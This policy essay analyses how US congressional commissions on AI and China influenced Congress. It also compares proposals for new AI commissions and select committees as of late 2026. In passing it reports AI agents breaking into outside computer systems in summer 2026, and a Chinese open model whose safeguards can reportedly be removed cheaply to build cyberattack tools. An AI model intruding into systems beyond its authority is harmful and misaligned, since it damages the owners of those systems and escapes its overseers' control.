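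Members of both parties talk about a race with China, but they use it to argue for opposite policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) gives several examples. Representative Brett Guthrie invoked the race at a committee session on a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries, and Representative Andy Barr used it to argue for coal. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to attack the Trump administration for letting China buy American chips. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

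Some scholars think the race metaphor is harmful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it leads legislators to remove any rule that might slow AI down, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation." Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" because they think "arms race" distorts how countries develop AI. Quotations like Cruz's show that some legislators make the race argument, but not that it changes votes, since a senator who already opposes regulation could cite it as an additional reason.

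### Following phrases from commissions to Congress

If commissions led Congress to talk about AI as a contest, some of their phrases should appear in what legislators said afterward. The clearest matches between commission and congressional texts are passages on the duties of a Pentagon steering committee and on which skills to test in recruits. Congress copied the NSCAI's wording in both, and neither passage mentions China.

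The best-known phrases about the AI contest are older than the commissions' work on AI. At a June 2025 hearing, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and added that many others had said so. The publication Transformer found the comparison in a 2017 Atlantic article, which a defense contractor had sponsored and produced with the think tank CSIS a year before Congress created the NSCAI.

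The US-China Commission made the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project famous in Washington in 2024, but it was already in use. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project." He wanted billions of dollars in government funding, and one official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

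The US-China Commission has also tried to supply vocabulary directly. In June 2026 it published a glossary of the "AI tech stack," meaning the layers from chips to models, and announced it in *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). A chapter title in its November report uses the same term. If legislators start talking about the "stack," the commission will not deserve much credit, because Roll Call was already writing about countries adopting "the American tech stack" in April.

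Legislators have sometimes been less careful than the commission's staff. USCC's March 2026 staff paper on Chinese open models distinguishes AGI from what China calls "general AI," a term it says has more to do with raising factory productivity than with matching the human mind. A member of Congress who adopted that distinction would find it harder to say that China is racing to build AGI.

The NSCAI's ideas may have spread more through its people than through its wording. Jason Matheny, one of its commissioners, later worked in the White House science office. Transformer, citing Wired, names him among the officials behind the October 2022 chip export controls, which resembled the commission's advice. This is plausible evidence that the commission influenced the executive branch. It is weaker evidence of influence on Congress, which spent the following years arguing over controls it had not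 designed.

### Other explanations

Competition with China was already a theme in Congress before the NSCAI. In the fall of 2016, Cruz opened a Senate hearing by warning that losing the lead in AI to China or Russia could have "grave implications for national security," according to Roll Call. The next year, China published its plan to lead the world in AI. In April 2018, four months before Congress created the commission, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead.

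Cruz's remark does not rule out the influence of the older US-China Commission, which had been sending Congress warnings about China since 2002. Those warnings may well have made legislators readier to see any new technology as a contest. That would be very hard to test, because nobody can observe a Congress that never received them.

Members of Congress also choose commissioners and write their instructions. Congress listed American competitiveness first among the nine subjects it told the NSCAI to examine, and the US-China Commission's mandate starts from the risks of trade with China. When either body reports that China is a threat, its commissioners are partly repeating the views of the members of Congress who chose them.

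Competition with China evidently worked better as a reason for things legislators already wanted than as a way to persuade them. Members did not already like two of the NSCAI's proposals, more green cards for scientists and $32 billion a year in research money. The commission presented both as ways to beat China, and Congress enacted neither.

Zhang and Kim (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, argue that Congress often led on China for much of the past decade, identifying risks and pressing presidents to act. They think it became more reactive in the first half of 2026 because the Trump administration was setting the pace. On this account, commissions did not have a leading role in either period.

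Events can also lead different groups to use similar language. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the release proved that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI. US-China commissioners said it supported their call for an AGI program. Legislators, companies and commissioners had all read the same news, so similar language after the release is poor evidence that one group copied another.

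Companies had strong reasons to promote the idea of an AI contest with China, and far more money than any commission. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's recommendations for the White House's 2025 AI plan, where the company used the contest to argue for policies ranging from data centers to looser copyright rules. But the influence of industry is hard to separate from that of the commissions. Eric Schmidt argued that the contest mattered as a former head of Google, an investor and the NSCAI's chair, and a senator who repeated his argument could have heard it from him in any of those roles.

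### Two reports in one week

On November 18, 2026, the US-China Commission warned Congress about Chinese open-weight models. Two days later Moolenaar and Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report with much the same warning. The timing initially suggests that the commission led Congress.

| | US-China Commission | House chairmen |
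|---|---|---|
| Authors | 12 outside experts, six chosen by each party's leaders | Republican heads of two committees |
| Evidence | Public hearings, staff papers, official briefings and a trip to China | Company documents, closed roundtables, classified briefings and agency advisories |
| Main worries | Data and cybersecurity | Dependence on cheap Chinese models, hidden behavior and cyberattacks |
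| Remedies | Independent assessments, time-limited permission for sensitive uses, disclosure of a model's origin | A ban in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, American open models, tracking of which models companies use |

The chairmen collected evidence that would have been hard for the commission to get. They began by sending letters to companies in April, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, gave briefings, and committee staff reviewed internal company records. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

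The chairmen's most alarming example was a model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer under American export restrictions. They wrote in their joint report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, that an American developer had tested Zhipu's newest open model in September. The developer found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen added that anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Their argument is about safety as well as China, since an American open model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal.

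The chairmen took their precedent from Congress's own history and didn't need a commission to suggest it. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

The dates are consistent with some influence. The US-China Commission's staff published their paper on China's open models in March, and the House inquiry began the next month. But others were raising the subject too. In September, Williams (2026) gave a similar warning for CSIS in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*. At a House cybersecurity hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair listed the spread of Chinese models into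 American software among the day's topics.

Footnotes could provide only limited evidence of the commission's influence. The reports came out two days apart, so neither group could have relied on the other's finished text. A House footnote could have cited the commission's March paper, but that would prove only that someone on the staff had found it, since staff often look for sources to support a conclusion they have already reached. In the foreword, the chairmen named the three companies and an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber defense agency as their main sources. They did not name the commission, though their reference to "public and government research" could include it.

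The commission and the two powerful Republican chairmen warned of the same danger in the same month, but they proposed different remedies for sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen wanted a ban, while the commission would allow a model for a limited time if it passed an assessment. Two groups working from a shared draft would probably have agreed on this. Both also had access to classified briefings that could have pointed them toward the danger, so the overlap in their warnings is weak evidence that the commission influenced Congress. A 2027 bill that included the commission's time-limited permission in similar words would be much better evidence.

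### The turn toward safety in 2026

While both groups were preparing their warnings about China, much of the debate in Congress shifted to the dangers of AI systems themselves. Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the response in Congress.

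Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) demanded a vote on their bill to create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that the incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) were promoting a bill to require an off switch that a person could activate. Representatives Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) had a broader bill on advanced AI.

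Outside groups made similar requests. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that more than two dozen safety advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish the details of its voluntary safety program.

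Tama found that commissions depend heavily on crises for their influence, but in 2026 a crisis changed the debate without a commission. Legislators took up safety quickly, which would be hard to explain if the commissions had fixed their view of AI as a contest.

The shift was not a complete break, because members had begun to worry before the summer. At a House roundtable in April, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse a lethal military action on moral grounds, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. In June 2025, members of Moolenaar's committee had debated how to balance speed and safety in the race with China, Fox Business reported in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

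A keyword count also misses some of the overlap between the two ways of talking. In their September letter, safety groups told senators that national security was at stake. Different readers could classify the House chairmen's warning about Zhipu as a safety argument or a China argument.

The incidents had changed what many members of Congress were talking about, but opponents of regulation still had the upper hand in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

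### The case for talking about security

Defenders of treating AI as a security issue can argue that it gets laws passed. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, as a criticism, that almost any proposal can succeed in Washington if its backers mention China. In 2023, a year of intense public interest in AI, the NDAA was Congress's only successful effort to make new AI policy, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023). Competition with China also helped win about $53 billion for chip programs in 2022.

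Some of the results are useful for safety. The fiscal 2025 NDAA ordered the National Security Agency to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which develops guidance on defending AI systems against attack. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for strict safety rules, praised several of the act's provisions in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 sections related to AI in the fiscal 2026 act. One requires testing standards and benchmarks for AI in national security. A bill that presented the same tests as consumer protection would probably not have received a committee vote yet.

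Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* called the testing rules "threadbare" compared with the guidance that the Biden White House issued in 2024, which listed specific risks and ways to reduce them, including independent reviews and protection for whistleblowers. But a later president can withdraw White House guidance without Congress's approval, so a weaker rule in a statute may last longer.

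The larger limitation is that a defense bill mostly covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Legislators can readily use it to require tests of a military system, but it is poorly suited to rules on how employers use AI in hiring. Those who rely on it will tend to leave labor and civil rights for later, whatever their own priorities. This may explain more of the imbalance in AI law than the commissions' reports do.

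Mentioning China does not guarantee that an AI proposal will succeed either. In June 2026, Representative Brian Mast was still arguing for the AI Overwatch Act six months after introducing it, according to an article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). An industry-funded group warned in 2025 that a patchwork of state AI laws would let China surge ahead, but the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to block most such laws for ten years. Congress has also passed an AI measure unrelated to China, the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed the House 409 to 2.

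## Proposals for a new AI commission

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills for two more AI commissions, one to design regulation and one to study AI's effects on the economy. A former Commerce Department adviser has called for a third, which would report on AI risk within six months. Some Senate Democrats would rather have a select committee of senators. None of these bodies existed in early December 2026.

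### The two bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026. The Senate bill, S. 4046, has a House companion, H.R. 8345.

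| | National AI Commission Act | Economy of the Future Commission Act |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Design a binding framework for regulating AI | Recommend laws on AI's economic effects |
| Branch | Legislative | Legislative |
| Members | 20, ten from each party | 10 voting members and four nonvoting deputy secretaries |
| Appointments | President names eight, four of them from opposition lists; four party leaders name three each | Senate majority leader and Speaker name three each; minority leaders name two each |
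| Sitting legislators | None required | Four, including both co-chairs |
| Powers | Request information; tell congressional committees if it can't get documents or testimony | Request information, hold hearings, issue subpoenas |
| Deadlines | Interim report six months after the last appointment, final report six months later, follow-up a year after that | Interim report 7 months after enactment, final report at 13 months |
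| Closure | 30 days after the follow-up report | 120 days after the final report |
| Budget | None stated | $5.25 million |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No appointee may have a personal or financial interest in the commission's work |
| Transparency | No clause on FACA or FOIA | Exempt from both |
| Status | Lapsed in January 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 |

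If Congress does not enact S. 4046 or its companion before early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A commission to design regulation

Lieu's commission would have studied how the government should regulate private uses of AI, a question the NSCAI mostly did not address. It would have classified those uses as posing unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, nearly the same categories European legislators were using in the AI law they were then negotiating. It would also have recommended how to divide regulatory work among agencies and considered whether a separate body could oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

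The bill provided for partisan balance more carefully than most commission statutes do. The president would have chosen four members freely and four from opposition lists, and each party's leaders would have chosen an equal number, giving each party ten members. The bill did not specify a voting rule, but under an ordinary majority vote neither party could have approved a report alone.

The bill also divided expertise into four categories (computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, and government) and allowed none of them a majority. This partly answers the complaint that technology executives had too much influence on the NSCAI. But "industry and workforce" is a single category, so leaders could have filled it with executives and left out unions. The bill also would not have barred commissioners from investing in AI companies.

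The deadlines were sensible. The NSCAI's first report was due before the commission's first full meeting, whereas Lieu's commission would have had six months from the appointment of its last member. The follow-up report would have let members correct advice that a year of progress in AI had made obsolete, and kept the staff together for that year to promote the final report. The sponsors did not say how to pay for the commission. It could have borrowed employees from agencies but would have needed a separate appropriation to hire its own.

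In the press release *REPS LIEU, BUCK, ESHOO AND SEN SCHATZ INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN, BICAMERAL BILL* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2023), Lieu said that transparency was critical and that the public would learn what information the commission had relied on. The bill did not guarantee this. FOIA would not have applied to the commission because it would have been a legislative-branch body. FACA might still have required it to open its meetings, as it did for the NSCAI, because the commission would have advised the president as well as Congress. The bill did not specify whether FACA applied, so another lawsuit could have decided the matter.

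### Why the 2023 bill stalled

The House sent the bill to its Science Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Senator Brian Schatz had planned to introduce a companion bill, but Senate leaders were already taking a different approach.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of AI Insight Forums with Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Senators heard from company executives, researchers and advocates. The forums needed no statute, so they could start at once, and senators kept control of the conclusions. Lieu's bill would have given much the same job to 20 appointees whom Schumer did not control. It is partly a guess that he saw the bill as a rival, because he never had to reject it publicly, but he had little reason to spend floor time on it.

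After months of forums, the senators released a "roadmap" in May 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it proposed no specific legislation and was meant to guide the committees as they wrote individual bills. According to an NPR report carried by the radio station WFDD, the senators' spending target of $32 billion by 2026 matched the 2021 report of the last commission, the NSCAI. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) spread the sum over three years, although the NSCAI had wanted that much every year. The borrowed figure is a modest sign that the NSCAI still had some influence three years after its final report.

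The House set up a Bipartisan AI Task Force, co-chaired by Lieu, where sitting members could study AI without waiting for his commission to become law. Buck resigned from the House in March 2024, and Eshoo did not run again that year, which left Lieu as the only original House sponsor still in office. In December 2025 the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy with Lieu among its co-chairs (Office of Representative Lofgren, 2025). Despite its name, it is a party group of legislators, not a congressional commission.

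### What S. 4046 would fix

Warner and Rounds knew the earlier commissions well. Warner had tried to put a fellow senator on the NSCAI, and Rounds had helped enact the Solarium Commission's main proposal. Their bill appears designed to address problems with those earlier commissions.

The bill's most obvious correction to the NSCAI's design is to include four sitting legislators, one chosen by each party leader. They must come from committees that handle subjects such as taxes, education, labor and appropriations. The NSCAI's civilian proposals often had no champion outside the armed services committees, and this rule would give the new commission several. The leaders are supposed to try to represent all 12 committees named in the bill, but four legislators could cover them only if they sat on an average of at least three each.

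S. 4046 itself appropriates the $5.25 million, so the commission would get its money immediately instead of waiting for a later bill. The amount is slightly more than Congress authorized for Solarium and about half of what the NSCAI had for its first year.

Both co-chairs, who must come from different parties, would have to sign a subpoena, so neither party could issue one alone. A witness who refused to comply could face prosecution under the same law that covers contempt of Congress. The NSCAI had no subpoena power and seldom needed it, because agencies and companies briefed it willingly. An inquiry into jobs would be more likely to need it, because the best evidence about how AI will affect employment may be in companies' internal hiring plans, which few companies would volunteer.

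S. 4046 also has a weaker version of the rule that required the Pentagon to respond to the NSCAI. The secretaries of the Treasury, commerce, labor and education would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of the final report. They would not have to accept or reject each recommendation, so a secretary could comply with a short, general assessment.

### What it would reopen

Secrecy would be a bigger problem under S. 4046 than it was with the NSCAI. EPIC won access to the NSCAI's meetings and records because the statute placed that commission in the executive branch. S. 4046 would place the new one in the legislative branch, where EPIC would have lost. Some secrecy could be justified, because companies would be more willing to share confidential plans and commissioners can compromise more easily in private. But Congress could protect company records without closing the meetings.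 It already applies FACA, which generally requires open meetings, to the US-China Commission, another legislative-branch body.

The secrecy also undermines the bill's ethics rule, which bars leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial stake in the commission's work. Read strictly, the rule would exclude every executive who sat on the NSCAI. It would also exclude a computer science professor with federal grants, because the commission must consider a national strategy for AI research funding. It might exclude a senator who owns technology shares. Leaders would probably read the rule more loosely. The bill does not require appointees to disclose their holdings to the public, and an outsider who suspected a conflict could not use FOIA to check.

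The commission could still accept donated services and property from companies, but not money, and its members and staff could not accept personal gifts. An AI company could therefore lend the commission analysts or software while the commission was deciding whether to recommend a tax that the company would pay.

The partisan balance is also weaker than in the 2023 bill. The commission is supposed to develop "consensus" recommendations, but a majority of the members present and voting could approve them. A party that controlled both chambers would choose six of the ten voting members. Republicans held both when Warner and Rounds introduced the bill, and Democrats will from January. The six appointees could not meet the quorum of seven on their own unless the nonvoting officials count toward it, which the text leaves unclear. The commission could legally issue a report approved 6–4 along party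 lines, but such a report would probably be useless.

The interim report would be due only seven months after enactment, and a new commission could spend most of that time getting staffed. The report would have to estimate changes in employment five and ten years ahead for each of the government's most detailed industry codes, of which there are about a thousand. It would also have to estimate federal revenue. The bill asks the commission to state how confident it is in the job estimates, and that confidence would often be low.

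S. 4046 is also broad, listing 14 topics that include unemployment benefits, self-driving vehicles, robotics, data-center electricity and the merits of open-weight models for small businesses. It does not list the safety of advanced AI systems. A private body, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, is already working on the bill's central topic. Led by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former House Speaker Paul Ryan, it plans to spend a year writing policy "playbooks." It did not have to wait for Congress, but it has no subpoena power and invites companies to help fund it.

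### Baird's six-month commission

Zoë Baird, who advised Raimondo on technology at the Commerce Department, wants a commission on the risks that S. 4046 leaves out. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argued that when the people building a technology warn that it could be catastrophic, the debate over whether to regulate it should end, and that the hard part is deciding what the government should do. The bipartisan commission would have six months to produce its first report. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public-interest groups, independent experts, and companies, including AI developers.

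She would put four questions to it:

1. What is the federal government's role, what abilities does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
2. What responsibilities do the developers and users of AI systems have, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information so that regulators can see a risk before it does harm?
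4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The first question matters because the government's main center for testing AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards and is not a regulator. Baird wants the commission to say plainly what testing ability the country needs and how fast officials could build it. The fourth question goes further than either the NSCAI or the US-China Commission did. Baird thinks an agreement may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

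Baird's historical examples are less encouraging than she suggests. One is the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reconsidered the purpose of the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. She credits it with drawing their attention to terrorism years before most Americans saw the danger. But the people Tama interviewed rated its influence slightly below the median, and the agencies changed little until the September 11 attacks.

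Her example of speed is a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, while she was its chief executive. Within six months it had a plan for intelligence agencies to share information, and she says agencies began adopting parts of it before the 9/11 Commission reported. The example is a good argument for starting work without Congress, but a poor guide to how fast a body created by Congress can move. The NSCAI took about seven months to get from its statute to its first full meeting. At that pace, a commission created in January 2027 would meet in August and finish its first report early in 2028.

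Baird hoped the work would start soon enough for the new Congress to use it by spring. That timeline was optimistic in October, and now only a private group could meet it.

### The case for acting now

Opponents of another commission can point to the amount of study already done. The NSCAI spent about two years on its final report. The Senate held forums on AI, the House formed a task force, and the US-China Commission has written about AI in each of its last three annual reports. Many of the proposals now before Congress, such as independent testing of advanced models, are not new.

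Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Senate leaders in September that Congress "does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts" about timelines or probabilities before responding (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, Office of Senator Gallego). A commission might narrow some of those disagreements, but it can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has the evidence.

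AI develops so quickly that any fixed schedule for a commission is risky. If Congress had passed Lieu's bill on the day he introduced it and everyone had met the deadlines, the final report would have appeared in August 2024 and the commission would have closed in September 2025, the year before AI agents broke into outside computer systems and Congress began serious work on AI safety. S. 4046 carries a similar risk. If it became law at the end of January 2027, its final report would arrive at the end of February 2028, during the presidential primaries.

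People can also support a commission in order to delay regulation. In a 2023 press release, Buck said he wanted Congress to consider expert opinions "before the government takes action." In the same release, the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the bill as a way for policymakers to understand AI fully "before considering how it might be regulated." Both may have been sincere, but a company that wanted no rules would also have had good reason to support a two-year study.

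The sponsors of the 2023 bill anticipated that a commission could become an excuse to delay legislation, so they included a statement that the bill was not meant to prevent Congress from passing AI laws while the commission worked. Such a statement has no legal force, and a legislator who wanted to wait could ignore it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who supported the bill, thought Congress should act on AI urgently while the commission worked on strategy for the next decade.

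The bill's history is the best evidence against the argument about delay. Congress did not create the commission, yet disagreement still kept it from passing broad AI regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the impasse to a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. If Lieu's commission had existed, Congress would have had a detailed framework to draw on in the summer of 2026, as it had the Hart-Rudman plan after September 11.

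A commission is worth having for decisions that are hard to reverse, but it is a waste of time for those Congress can easily revise. Congress can require independent testing of the most capable models now and amend the law later if the tests are badly designed. A new regulatory agency or an agreement with China would be much harder to reverse, and a year of study could improve either. Baird makes roughly the same distinction. She would require embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review right away, and leave the wider regulatory system to the commission.

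### A committee of senators instead

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on January 3, 2027. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to put limits on AI quickly. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, proposing a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

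In his September letter, Gallego had already asked for a bipartisan select committee from the start of the new Congress, with subpoena power and a requirement to produce legislative recommendations. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico was calling for one by the end of that month.

A select committee is a temporary or special committee of legislators. The Senate can create one by its own vote, which is a major practical advantage. Creating a commission requires a law, so the House must also agree, and the president must sign the bill or Congress must override a veto. Members of a select committee could also offer amendments and vote, which commissioners from outside Congress cannot do.

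An AI committee would not necessarily be able to send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper wanted it to complement the existing committees, and Gallego wrote of recommendations, so both seem to have had an advisory body in mind. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly investigates and publicizes, while other committees write the bills. Without power over legislation, an AI committee would still have to persuade the chairs of Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services, who may not welcome a rival.

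The two senators also differed over what the committee was for. Gallego insisted that its membership and leadership be bipartisan. Hickenlooper wrote that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." That is normal in a party leadership race, but a Republican senator who read it would hesitate to join. Democrats expected to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster.

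Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that Van Hollen instead favored a joint committee of both chambers, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. The committee would hear from a range of experts while the Senate moved existing bipartisan bills. He wanted "enforceable guardrails today" and a longer-term framework later. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the staff of technical experts that Congress closed in 1995. That may be the most useful part of his plan, since a permanent office could advise every committee and would not close after one report.

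Schumer won the leadership race on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His spokesperson had told Newsweek that he was working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, and did not mention a commission or a select committee. He may still agree to either, but in 2023 he preferred a process that he ran himself, and his plans for 2027 look similar.

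The new majority can investigate without a select committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that Democrats have promised to open with the subpoena power they are about to gain. Jeffries, who is in line to be Speaker, has promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. These inquiries may turn up useful facts, but they will also make AI more partisan. Solarium's staff thought they had succeeded partly because cybersecurity was not a partisan subject.

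### Which design could influence Congress

The table compares the four designs on the main conditions that past studies link to influence.

| Condition | 2023 act | S. 4046 | Baird's commission | Select committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recent crisis | Alarm about ChatGPT, but no disaster | Worry about jobs, but no sudden shock | AI break-ins of summer 2026 | AI break-ins of summer 2026 |
| A narrow mandate | One framework, covering all uses of AI | 14 topics | Four very broad questions | Nearly every issue AI raises |
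| A quick start | Needs a law | Needs a law, but brings its own money | Needs a law | Needs only a Senate vote |
| Agreement between the parties | Equal numbers | 6–4 split with co-chairs from both parties | Bipartisan, with no numbers given | Depends on how the Senate sets it up |
| Members who can vote in Congress | None required | Four of ten | Committee leaders | All |
| Time to promote the report | A year | Four months | Not specified | As long as the Senate keeps it open |

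Given these conditions, a select committee has the best chance of affecting a law in 2027, because it could start while legislators are still alarmed. Its weakness is that sitting legislators answer to their parties, the same problem that defeated the Simpson-Bowles plan. If every Republican on the committee dissented from its report, senators would learn nothing about what could get 60 votes.

S. 4046 is better designed than the NSCAI was for getting civilian proposals through Congress, and it deals with a problem on which the parties have not fully taken sides. It would be stronger with equal numbers from each party, open meetings and public disclosure of members' finances, all of which Congress could add in a few lines. Giving the commission a year to promote its report, as the 2023 bill proposed, would cost more but would probably improve its proposals' chances in Congress more than the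 subpoena power would.

Baird's plan addresses the right subject, but its schedule is unrealistic. Her membership list is sound by Tama's standard, because committee leaders have more political standing than engineers. However, it also gives AI developers seats on a body that would decide how to regulate them, and she proposed no rule on conflicts of interest. The ethics clause in S. 4046 would bar those developers altogether, so a commission on AI risk would need a rule between these extremes, such as letting companies testify and comment on drafts but not vote.

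Drafting bill text was the NSCAI's most effective practice, but none of the four designs requires members to do it. They could still choose to, but their staff would need to know from the start which committee would receive the drafts. Congress has not settled that for AI regulation, as it has for Pentagon hiring.
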